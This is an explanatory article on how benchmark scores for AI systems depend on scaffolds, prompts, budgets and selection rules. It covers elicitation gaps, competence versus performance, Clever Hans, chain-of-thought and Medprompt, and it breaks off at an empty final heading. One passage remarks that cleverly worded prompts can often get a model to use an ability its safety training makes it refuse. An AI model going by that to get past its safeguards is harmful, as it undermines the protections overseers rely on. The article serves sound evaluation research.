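# AI results reached "with some practice": real capability or human scaffolding and prompting effort?

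## What "with some practice" means when an AI result is reported

Researchers test an artificial intelligence (AI) system by giving it tasks and counting how many it gets right, often alongside people who try the same tasks. The count depends on both the system and the practice behind the result, which means all the work, by people or by the system itself, between a first attempt and the published result. That work can take an afternoon or several weeks, and headlines seldom mention it.

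Reports of AI results usually reduce the practice behind them to a short caveat. "The AI beat the experts, with some practice" may mean that engineers watched the system fail, rewrote its instructions or the software around it, and tried again. It may mean that the system had many attempts, kept notes from one attempt to the next, or went through extra training on that kind of task. Or it may mean that the user learned how to prompt it. These readings differ on who or what produced the improvement, and on who else can expect the same result.

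The dispute over credit continues. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the same OpenAI model scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with one piece of surrounding software and 99.9% with another. Constantin (2026) credited the software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

### Models, prompts, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from billions of internal numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further on a particular kind of task, which is called fine-tuning. The prompt is the text the model is given, including the question and any instructions, examples or documents. On its own, the model answers one prompt and stops. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026),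 a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, explains that the model has no memory between calls. The model can write a request to search the web or run a program, but other software has to carry it out.

That other software is the scaffold, also known as the harness. It sends the model a description of the task, reads the reply, runs whatever tool the model asked for, puts the result into the next prompt, and goes round again until the work is finished or the budget runs out. A model and a scaffold together make an agent. (Some people use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that runs them. Others use "harness" for everything except the model. One of the glossary's writers had asked around at a machine learning conference in 2026 and heard many explanations that did not converge.)

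A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GAIA, for example, has 466 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. When a company publishes an agent's benchmark score, the score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that lets the model act as an agent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that a test of an agent evaluates "the harness and the model working together".

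### What goes into a score

For a fixed set of tasks, one can write the score as a function:

$$S = f(M;\ p,\ c,\ t,\ b,\ r)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $p$ the prompt, $c$ the scaffold, $t$ the tools, $b$ the budget and $r$ the selection rule. The budget covers money, computing time and reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The selection rule sets how many attempts the system gets and which of them counts, so it can greatly change the reported success rate of the same agent. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of passing a task will pass three times in a row only about 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, it will pass at least once in three tries about 98% of the time.

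Everything after the semicolon is the set-up, $u$ for short. The default score is what the model gets in a plain set-up, $u_0$, that nobody has adjusted for the task. If $U$ is the collection of set-ups that somebody has tried, then

$$\text{elicitation gap} = \max_{u \in U} S(M, u) - S(M, u_0)$$

or, in words, best score minus default score. Elicitation is the effort to find the better set-ups. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives a list of the usual methods in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, scaffolds, and arrangements in which copies of the model criticise one another. AISI also points to research that equates the gains from such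 methods with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

The gap is less well defined than the formula suggests, because it depends on how hard somebody searched. A gap of zero may only mean that nobody tried anything. The default is also a convention. In a post on why benchmarking is hard, the research group Epoch AI compared four widely used code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 questions. Each library used a different prompt template, and their default temperatures (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) ranged from 0 to 1. These differences hardly mattered on such a simple test, but Epoch AI found that on tests of agents, the choice of scaffold matters more than anything else in the set-up.

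Taking a maximum also rewards luck. Suppose ten set-ups are equally good, and each gives the model a 40% chance on each of 100 tasks. The ten scores will still scatter around 40 with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of them will average between 47 and 48. That is an elicitation gap of more than 7 points with no improvement behind it. (Real benchmarks scatter less, because a model passes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time.)

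### Who does the practising

Engineers do the practising, by changing the system's prompt, scaffold and tools. In a trivial case, described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), staff puzzled by a low score found that the model did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Other cases take weeks, and even a careful study may not give every model the same effort. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) notes that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its best-known paper and did less for the others.

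When the system itself practises, more of the work happens during the run. Repeated attempts use up budget and require a rule for selecting among them. Notes need a scaffold to store them, though the model may decide what to write. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra made up its own algebraic shorthand for keeping track of a game. Fine-tuning changes $M$, so the "before" and "after" scores no longer belong to quite the same model, and it is harder to ask what "the model" could do all along.

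Users practise by learning what to ask for and how. In a report on learning curves among Claude users, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The difference fell to about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and was about 4 with further controls for model, country and type of use. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, the early adopters were self-selected, and the data exclude people who got poor results and left.

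Experiments avoid the self-selection. Columbia Business School describes two, with nearly 3,750 participants, in which people wrote prompts for either an older or a newer image generator (DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3). Roughly half of the newer generator's advantage came from users adapting their prompts when the task was to reproduce a target picture, but most of it came from the generator itself when the task was to design a logo. Both systems are old now, and neither is a language model, but the difference between two tasks in the same research programme is a good reason not to assume a fixed ratio between what the user and the machine contribute.

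### An invented example

In this made-up example, a team gives a model 100 tasks in a plain set-up and the model solves 40. The team spends two weeks reading the failures, rewriting the prompt and adding checks to the scaffold, always testing on the same 100 tasks, until the model solves 70. The team then freezes the set-up and runs 100 held-out tasks, which neither the model nor the team has seen, and the model solves 58. Ordinary users who try the same kind of tasks without the team's prompt or scaffold get 45 in 100 right.

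The elicitation gap is 70 − 40 = 30 points. If the plain set-up would also score 40 on the held-out tasks, then 58 − 40 = 18 of those points carry over to new tasks and 70 − 58 = 12 do not. A real team should check that assumption, because the new tasks might be harder. The 12 points are some mixture of luck and instructions that fit quirks of the original tasks, such as a hint about a file format that never comes up again.

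| Score | Conditions | The question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Plain set-up, no adjustment | How does the model do with no special help? |
| 70 | Two weeks of adjustment, same tasks | How high can this team push the score on tasks it can study? |
| 58 | Adjusted set-up, held-out tasks | How well does the adjusted system handle new work of this kind? |
| 45 | Ordinary users, own prompts | What do people get from it today? |

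None of these is the "true" score. The headline is a problem because the choice of score can decide whether the AI beats a human baseline, meaning the performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. If experts average 55, the AI beats them at 70 and 58 but loses at 45 and 40. If experts average 60, it beats them only at 70, and that lead depends on points the AI loses when the tasks change.

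Whether to use 40 or a tuned score depends partly on the purpose. Epoch AI argues that a standardised scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, while assessing the frontier calls for leading products such as Claude Code. Customising the scaffold for each model makes the comparison harder to interpret and encourages people to tune towards the test.

The 13 points between 58 and 45 differ from the 12 lost on new tasks, because the adjusted set-up works on new tasks but users don't have it. If the team built it into the product, much of that 13-point gap might close without any change to the model.

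A real version of this study would also have less clear results. With 100 tasks in each set, the difference between 70 and 58 has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so the 12-point loss could be mostly chance. Even a reliable 18-point gain wouldn't show where the improvement came from, because a scaffold that reminds the model to check its work and one that contains a hand-written solver for the hard part could both produce gains that carry over.

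### Two opposite errors

Readers can easily credit a model with its engineers' work. Starace ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a scaffold that split the job between a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's best score at that level was 82%. GPT-5.5 in its best scaffold therefore leads Opus in the simple loop by 26 points, but the two are about level when each uses its best scaffold. Readers can't correct for this by applying a standard discount, because the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5.5's score by only 6 points.

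The 28-point swing for Opus excludes runs spoiled by a fault on the provider's side. Counting those runs as failures halves the swing to 14 points, which would still be enough to change the order of many leaderboards. The simple loop also came with different tools, so the comparison mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools.

The opposite error is to conclude from a careless test that a model lacks an ability. Sometimes the test setup is faulty. Anthropic found that as many as 6% of the tasks in its runs of one coding benchmark were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Epoch AI found that a hosting service never received the reasoning-effort setting for an open model, so the model performed the same at "low", "medium" and "high". The tasks themselves can also be faulty. One benchmark asked agents to write a script without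 saying where to save it, then checked for it in a particular place. Anthropic advises that when current frontier models fail a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken.

Other careless tests run correctly but use an old or lightly equipped model, and the write-up then generalises to AI as a whole. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that about half of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% of full texts disclosed whether it was on. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, on an index that puts GPT-5 at 150. That figure relies on estimated test dates because most papers don't give one. Among the 746 papers that did state a date and tested a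 model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they cannot say how many of the negative findings would have changed.

One clean success is enough to show that this model in this set-up can do the task, but a failure only rules out the set-ups the testers tried. A skilled or malicious user may keep trying others after the testers stop, which is why AISI puts so much effort into avoiding underestimates. A firm choosing software for its own staff has more reason to worry about overestimates, because it could pay for software expecting the 70 and get the 45.

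## When help reveals an ability and when it supplies one

Deciding whether help revealed an ability or supplied one requires a definition of what the model could already do. When a reminder to check its work raises a model's score, the model seems to deserve the credit because the reminder only got it to do something it could already do, whereas the programmer seems to deserve the credit for a gain from a hand-written solver. But a language model will produce almost any text under some prompt, even if only one that contains the text, so a prompt that leads to the right answer doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, nor does failure under a plain prompt prove that it lacked it.

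### Competence and performance

Linguists have faced a version of this problem with people. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of native English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose the thread of a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their attention slips or their memory runs out, whereas an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin doesn't know the language.

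To tell the two apart, researchers change the test so that the suspected obstacle no longer matters. Babies drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Psychologists suspected poor motor control, so they used a test that required only looking, and babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface. The method can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

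Firestone wants "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or fit the task to each. Elicitation experiments follow the same logic. The testers suspect that something other than the ability they care about is causing the failure, so they remove it and look again. (METR sorts the failures of AI agents into spurious and real ones on similar grounds.)

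*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. It avoids the word "knowledge", whose meaning isn't obvious for a language model. The format of a test can keep a model from showing its competence. In one experiment the paper describes, Hu and Frank asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and separately compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. Test conditions can also make a comparison with people misleading, if the people get instructions and practice and the models get neither.

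A model can also fail because it has too little computation. There are many step-by-step problems that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, cannot solve if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation, much as pen and paper let a student finish a sum that is too long to do in their head. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers. After a few rounds it filled a gap in a sentence about glow sticks and jars with the wrong word, and after more rounds it preferred the right one. It received no new information between rounds, so this is a very clear case of help revealing an ability.

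Most cases are messier, because people disagree about which parts of a task belong to the ability and which are obstacles to it. Models could solve letter puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code. A code tool removes an obstacle if counting is separate from analogy, but does part of the task if the puzzle is also meant to test working out successors in an unfamiliar order. The scores are the same either way, so researchers have to define the ability before they can judge whether the help supplied it.

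### Success if the model tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapt an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if they would do it if they chose to. Their version for models is, roughly:

$$M \text{ can do } X \iff \text{for some set-up } u,\ \Pr(\text{success} \mid M \text{ tries to do } X,\ u) \text{ is high}$$

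An output counts as an attempt at X if doing X explains it better than doing something else would, so a model can "try" without having a will. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The answer doesn't have to be right, so a model that never carries the one could still be trying to add.

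Suppose someone prompts the model to output 57 whatever the question. It gets 23 + 34 right, but it would also output 57 for 24 + 34. The better explanation is that it is repeating a number, so the correct answer isn't evidence that it can add.

"Reliably" (the high probability in the formula) means across a range of tasks. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every piece of text at random. It has some chance of producing any correct answer but has no interesting abilities. Still, one success at something hard, such as a long proof, is strong evidence of ability because luck is an unlikely explanation. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar tasks, so a single failure is weak evidence that a capability is missing. The reliability required depends on the ability,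 and for a dangerous one, even a single success may be too many.

The analysis is most useful for splitting a score into how often a model attempts a task and how often its attempts succeed. Suppose two models each get 36 of 100 tasks right. Model A attempts only 40 and refuses or drifts off task on the other 60, while Model B attempts all 100. A prompt that gets A to attempt everything might raise its score to 90, but it would do nothing for B. Harding and Sharadin read worked examples in a prompt as this sort of help, since they partly serve to show the model which task to attempt. Step-by-step prompting instead raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Safety training mostly lowers the rate of trying, so a cleverly worded prompt can often elicit an ability the model otherwise refuses to use.

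The figure of 90 is based on the assumption that the 60 unattempted tasks are no harder than the other 40. If A attempts only the easy ones, its success rate is weak evidence of how well it would do on the rest. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs as non-attempts.

Some cases are harder for the account. Harding and Sharadin imagine an expert, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has memorised every vase in the test. He would fail on new vases, so he lacks the general ability, but an auctioneer who only handles those vases could still employ him. An ability claim therefore needs a stated range of tasks. Or suppose that safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to try to write hate speech. "It would succeed if it tried" might still be true, yet it seems wrong to say that the model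 can do it. Harding and Sharadin concede this problem and point to a repair from the literature on human ability, which adds the condition that the model must be at all likely to do something that would lead to success.

A scaffold that finds every sum in the input and sends it to a calculator is a harder case. The output changes when the numbers change, stays the same when only the wording changes, and is always right. It passes the test for trying, although the model's weights contributed nothing. Harding and Sharadin can exclude this case only by drawing a boundary. They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and say that a complex enough scaffold creates a new model. They also call the choice of boundary largely conventional, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. That is sensible, but it means that whether the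 model gets credit for the ability depends on the boundary rather than on the analysis of "can".

### Drawing the boundary around the whole system

If the boundary is a convention, one can draw it around the whole agent, including the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) holds that the harness, not the model, determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement system for agents on reasoning tasks, likewise evaluates the whole agent.

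Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a version of this view in 1998, arguing that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains that, on their account, a person and a device that interact in both directions form a "coupled system" that is cognitive in its own right. *The Library Theorem* (2026) applies the idea to a model with an indexed file store, and calls the pair a different cognitive system rather than a model with a tool. This holds only while the model consults the store, because the two are not coupled when the model ignores the index and answers from memory.

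The user fits less easily into the system. Clark and Chalmers required the device to be reliably available, easy to reach and automatically trusted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that teams of people and AI go wrong mainly through automatic trust. Someone who uses a language model well checks what it produces, so the model is "consulted, not extended". Even without the idea of extended minds, people can do things with a model that neither could do alone. Harding and Sharadin also allow that "inexperienced programmers can create malware using M" may be true even if "M can create malware" is false.

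It is practical to assess the whole system, since that is what firms buy and attackers use. The model's name is also a less complete description of that system than it used to be. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that agents are gaining the ability to modify their own harnesses, so a reader needs to know which harness was used and how it changed during the run.

But a model and its scaffold can be used separately. Users may get the model without the scaffold, and next year's model may go into this year's scaffold, so a forecaster needs to know which of the two improved. *When Agents Fail* (2026) rightly treats benchmark scores as measures of the whole system, but still separates the contributions. A harness that is awkward for a particular model can stop it from using abilities it has, while one with a lot of task-specific support can do part of the solving.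 Testers can learn about each part's contribution by swapping models and scaffolds.

### A calculator, a hint and a horse

Someone who multiplies two seven-digit numbers on a calculator shows that they can tell when a problem calls for multiplication, enter the right numbers and notice an absurd result, but not that they can do the multiplication by hand. A model that calls a tool gets credit for the same skills. It gets less credit if the scaffold decides when to use the tool, or if an engineer wrote the tool for one benchmark, since a calculator is made for general use. It gets more if it writes the program itself, because it has then made the tool as well as used it.

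Hints to an examinee range from "show your working" through "try a substitution" to the answer itself. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) tested part of this range on mathematical problems. Some prompts gave the model the answer outright, and others gave it as an expression with two or four arithmetic operators, presented either as a professor's opinion or as a leaked line of restricted data. Even the longest expression replaces the original problem with short arithmetic. The comparison with an examinee fails in part because people already know how exams work, so a hint about the format of the answer looks trivial to them even though it may decide whether a model passes. A model with fixed weights also needs the hint in its prompt on every run, while a student may remember it next time.

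The horse Clever Hans became famous in Germany in 1904 for answering questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him with great patience and believed in the results. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when nobody knew |
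| --- | --- | --- |
| Tapping a number shown on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Picking out a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

In another test Hans wore large blinders. He got 89% right when he could still see the questioner, and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst noticed that questioners bent forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right number, which stopped it.

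*Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the argument that prompt engineering is a sophisticated version of the Clever Hans effect. That is a fair worry when engineers know the answers and keep adjusting the prompt until the model produces them. It is a poor description of a frozen prompt on an open mathematical problem, where nobody knows the answer and so nobody can cue it. Hans also had a real ability to read movements so small that most onlookers never saw them. And a model can find cues in the wording of a question, without a person supplying them. For *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), researchers built simple classifiers that were given only the words and word pairs in a question, and these predicted the correct answers with good accuracy on many multiple-choice benchmarks.

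### Four questions to put to a result

If the help contained information about the answer, the success is no evidence of ability, though the model may have the ability anyway. Hans's right answers left open whether he could add, until trials in which his questioner didn't know the answer showed that he couldn't. Information can also get in through the choice of which attempt to count. On a test with four options, a random guesser with ten attempts hits the right option at least once 94% of the time, so a person who knows the answer and picks the best attempt is supplying nearly everything. This worry mostly goes away if the team froze the set-up before anybody chose the tasks and nobody who knew the answers stepped in afterwards. The hand-written solver still passes this test, because it contains a method but no answers.

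Giving the same help to a much weaker model can show whether the help is solving the task itself, provided that both the gains and the final scores are compared. If the help raises a strong model's score from 40 to 70 and a weak model's from 10 to 70, it is making up for nearly everything the weak model lacks. If it raises the weak model's score only from 10 to 40, the gains are equal but the gap between the models is unchanged, and the cause could be as simple as a repair to the program that reads the answers. If the weak model gains nothing, that suggests the strong one is contributing something, but perhaps only skill at operating the scaffold, which *When Agents Fail* separates from the model's underlying capabilities. Gains can differ widely even between strong models, as with the 28 and 6 points that Starace measured on GAIA.

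If a gain disappears on held-out tasks, it was specific to the original tasks, like the 12 points that the invented team lost. Even a gain that remains may still depend on a shortcut that works for the whole family of tasks. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one statement follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that it was largely using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. More tasks of the same kind would not have exposed this, but BERT's performance fell when the researchers wrote examples on which the rules give the wrong answer. Held-out tasks are therefore more informative when somebody has chosen them so that the most likely shortcut fails.

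The remaining question is whether the model could have produced the help itself. If it can write the reminder or the solver from a plain set-up, with similar resources, the engineer mainly saved it time. GPT-6 Astra, for example, devised its own shorthand for keeping track of a puzzle game. Only a trial can establish this, and the testers must not tell the model which tasks failed or why, because that diagnosis may be the most valuable part of the engineer's work. If one in fifty of the model's own scaffolds works and a person picks it out, that choice is also help. A model that can't write the right prompt may still have the ability that the prompt brings out, just as most people who use a calculator competently couldn't build one.

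The reminder and the solver differ most on the second and last of these tests. A reminder to check helps only a model that can find its own mistakes, while a good solver helps nearly any system that can call it. If the model can write the solver itself, there is much less reason to treat the two differently.

The answers will rarely be a simple yes or no, because ability comes in degrees. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on a model's probability of solving a given task. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, the model effectively cannot solve the task, and above the higher one it solves the task reliably. Where to put the higher threshold is a choice. A 60% success rate may be enough for code that automatic tests will check but useless for work that nobody will check.

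The resources needed to bring out an ability vary at least as much. Harding and Sharadin suggest using the computing budget for fine-tuning as a measure of how hard an ability is to bring out. If very little training, relative to the original amount, produces the behaviour, the model probably already had the ability. As the amount grows, the training looks more like teaching, with no obvious point at which bringing out an ability becomes supplying it. The same is true of money per task and engineers' time. The word "can" covers both a model that succeeds nine times in ten for a dollar after a one-line reminder and one that succeeds one time in ten for a thousand dollars in a scaffold that took a month to write.

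## How much the wording of a prompt changes the result

Rewording the prompt is the easiest kind of practice, because it needs no new software or further training. In 2023, the choice of prompting method could still determine which of two leading models performed better. Newer models respond much less to the old techniques, but they still produce worse work when the prompt leaves out information they need.

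### How a prompt works when the weights stay fixed

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. For a prompt $x$ and an output of $n$ tokens,

$$\Pr(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_w(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Editing the prompt $x$ doesn't change the weights $w$, but $x$ appears in every factor, so changing a few words can shift the whole output.

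An instruction such as "answer with a single letter" makes some continuations much more likely than others. Worked examples do the same by setting a pattern. If a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is the French translation of the fourth word.

A request to reason works differently, because it changes what the model writes before it answers. If $z$ is the written reasoning and $a$ the answer, the model draws the answer from $p_w(a \mid x, z)$ instead of $p_w(a \mid x)$. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result in the next step as if it had been in the prompt all along. (The same goes for an intermediate result that is wrong.)

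### Worked examples and written reasoning

Worked examples became a standard prompting technique with GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one example ("one-shot"), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). It scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively on TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz. The few-shot score was the highest yet for a model answering without looking anything up, including fine-tuned models.

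Examples of other quiz questions don't contain the answer to the next one, so most of the 7-point gain probably came from showing the model what kind of answer to give. Brown and colleagues did not settle whether a model learns a new task from its examples or only recognises one from its training. They also pointed out that people can need examples, since it is unclear from a request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" which columns the table should have.

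Few-shot prompting did little for problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed the examples in the prompt so that each one included the working. In their illustration, the example question is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model then has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6. When the example gave only Roger's total, 11, the model wrongly answered 27. When the example spelled out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote out its own steps and got 9, the correct answer.

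Eight examples of this sort more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. (PaLM was Google's model at the time.) Small models gained nothing, and often did worse, because they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. The examples therefore brought out something that the large models had and the small ones lacked, rather than doing the arithmetic for the models.

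Wei and colleagues also tested why the written steps helped. When models instead wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, which gave them extra computation but no content, scores barely improved on those without the steps. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. Asking for only an equation helped with one- and two-step problems but not much with GSM8K. The exact phrasing mattered less. Three people wrote their own versions of the reasoning, and all three versions clearly beat examples without reasoning.

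### When the format decided the ranking

Other changes to a prompt had large effects even though they left its meaning the same. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the instructions, the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout: capital letters, spacing, the punctuation between a label and its text, or Roman numerals in place of letters. It tested ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a largest gap of 56 in a wider search of 320 layouts.

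The gap between the best and worst scores always includes some luck, but luck doesn't easily explain why the layouts also changed which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other led by at least 2 points in a second layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. No layout was good for every model, so testing two models with the same prompt doesn't make the comparison fair.

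One remedy is to test many wordings. *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 techniques on ten software tasks, using ten versions of each technique so that no score depended on a single phrase. Even then, pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on whether a version was faithful to its technique (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A finding that role prompting or self-criticism works therefore applies to a rather loosely defined group of prompts.

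The best-known reversal involved two of the leading models of 2023. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to reach the level of human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which experts score an estimated 89.8%. The report gave scores for two prompting methods:

| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
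| 32 sampled chains of reasoning | 90.04% | 87.29% |

With the second method, Gemini wrote 32 chains of reasoning. If enough of them reached the same answer, Gemini gave that answer. Otherwise, it gave the answer that was most likely without reasoning. Google used a separate set of questions to choose how much agreement to require.

Switching from five examples to 32 chains raised Gemini's score by more than 6 points and GPT-4's by less than 1, which put Gemini ahead. With 32 chains, Gemini also passed human experts by about a quarter of a point, whereas with five examples it trailed them by 6 points. Both results are legitimate measurements, and Google published both, but only the 32-chain result supports the headline. Much of the difference comes from the larger budget of 32 attempts and the rule for choosing among them, rather than from the prompt's wording.

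### Medprompt and the specialist models

A month earlier, Microsoft researchers had used prompting to raise a general model's score above that of a medical one. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 mainly on MedQA, which has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With five fixed examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.4%, below the 86.5% of Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical questions. With a prompting procedure called Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2%.

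In Medprompt, GPT-4 first writes out its reasoning and an answer for each of a set of practice questions, and a program discards the questions it got wrong. For each exam question, the program then finds the five most similar remaining practice questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most frequent answer.

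Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time. Written reasoning raised the score by 3.4 points, and worked examples and the shuffled vote each raised it by 2.2 points. The researchers call these figures approximate because the parts interact, so adding them in a different order would have given different numbers.

Medprompt seems to have revealed an ability in GPT-4 much more than it supplied one. GPT-4 provided most of the medical content in the prompts, while people contributed the method and the answers to the practice questions. With the same simple set-up, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used its own reasoning and 83.8% when they used reasoning written by clinicians. The researchers also kept a fifth of every dataset unseen until the end, and Medprompt averaged 91.3% on that part and 90.6% on the rest. On eight further exams, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing,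 it raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points, about as much as in medicine.

The comparison with Med-PaLM 2 has two limitations. GPT-4 may have seen some of the exam questions in training. The researchers checked for this and found no sign of it, but could not rule it out. Med-PaLM 2 also relied on elaborate prompting, and many of its answers came from a scheme that called the model 44 times per question, compared with five for Medprompt.

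### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outputs) to reason at length before answering. Prompts no longer had to include an instruction to think step by step.

When Microsoft's team returned to the same exams in *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with all of Medprompt. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the gap, because o1-preview also led by 98.2% to 92.7% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended. GPT-4 with Medprompt scored higher on one test, of clinical knowledge, by 95.8% to 93.6%.

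The team then tried the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview. Including five worked examples lowered its MedQA score and its average score on the other tests. A tailored description of the task helped slightly. Voting over several runs helped on every benchmark, though again this gain comes more from extra computation than from wording. Some MedQA questions have faulty answer keys, and a model scoring 96% has little room to improve. These limits could hide the benefit of a good prompt, but they can't explain why worked examples lowered the scores.

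Telling the model how quickly to answer still had an effect. Nori and colleagues wrote one prompt that described an emergency and demanded a quick answer, and another that told the model to take its time and ended, "I will be very sad if you answer quickly and get it wrong." The second produced considerably more reasoning and, on the whole, better scores. Many newer models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls this more directly.

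### Politeness, repetition and a hundred tries

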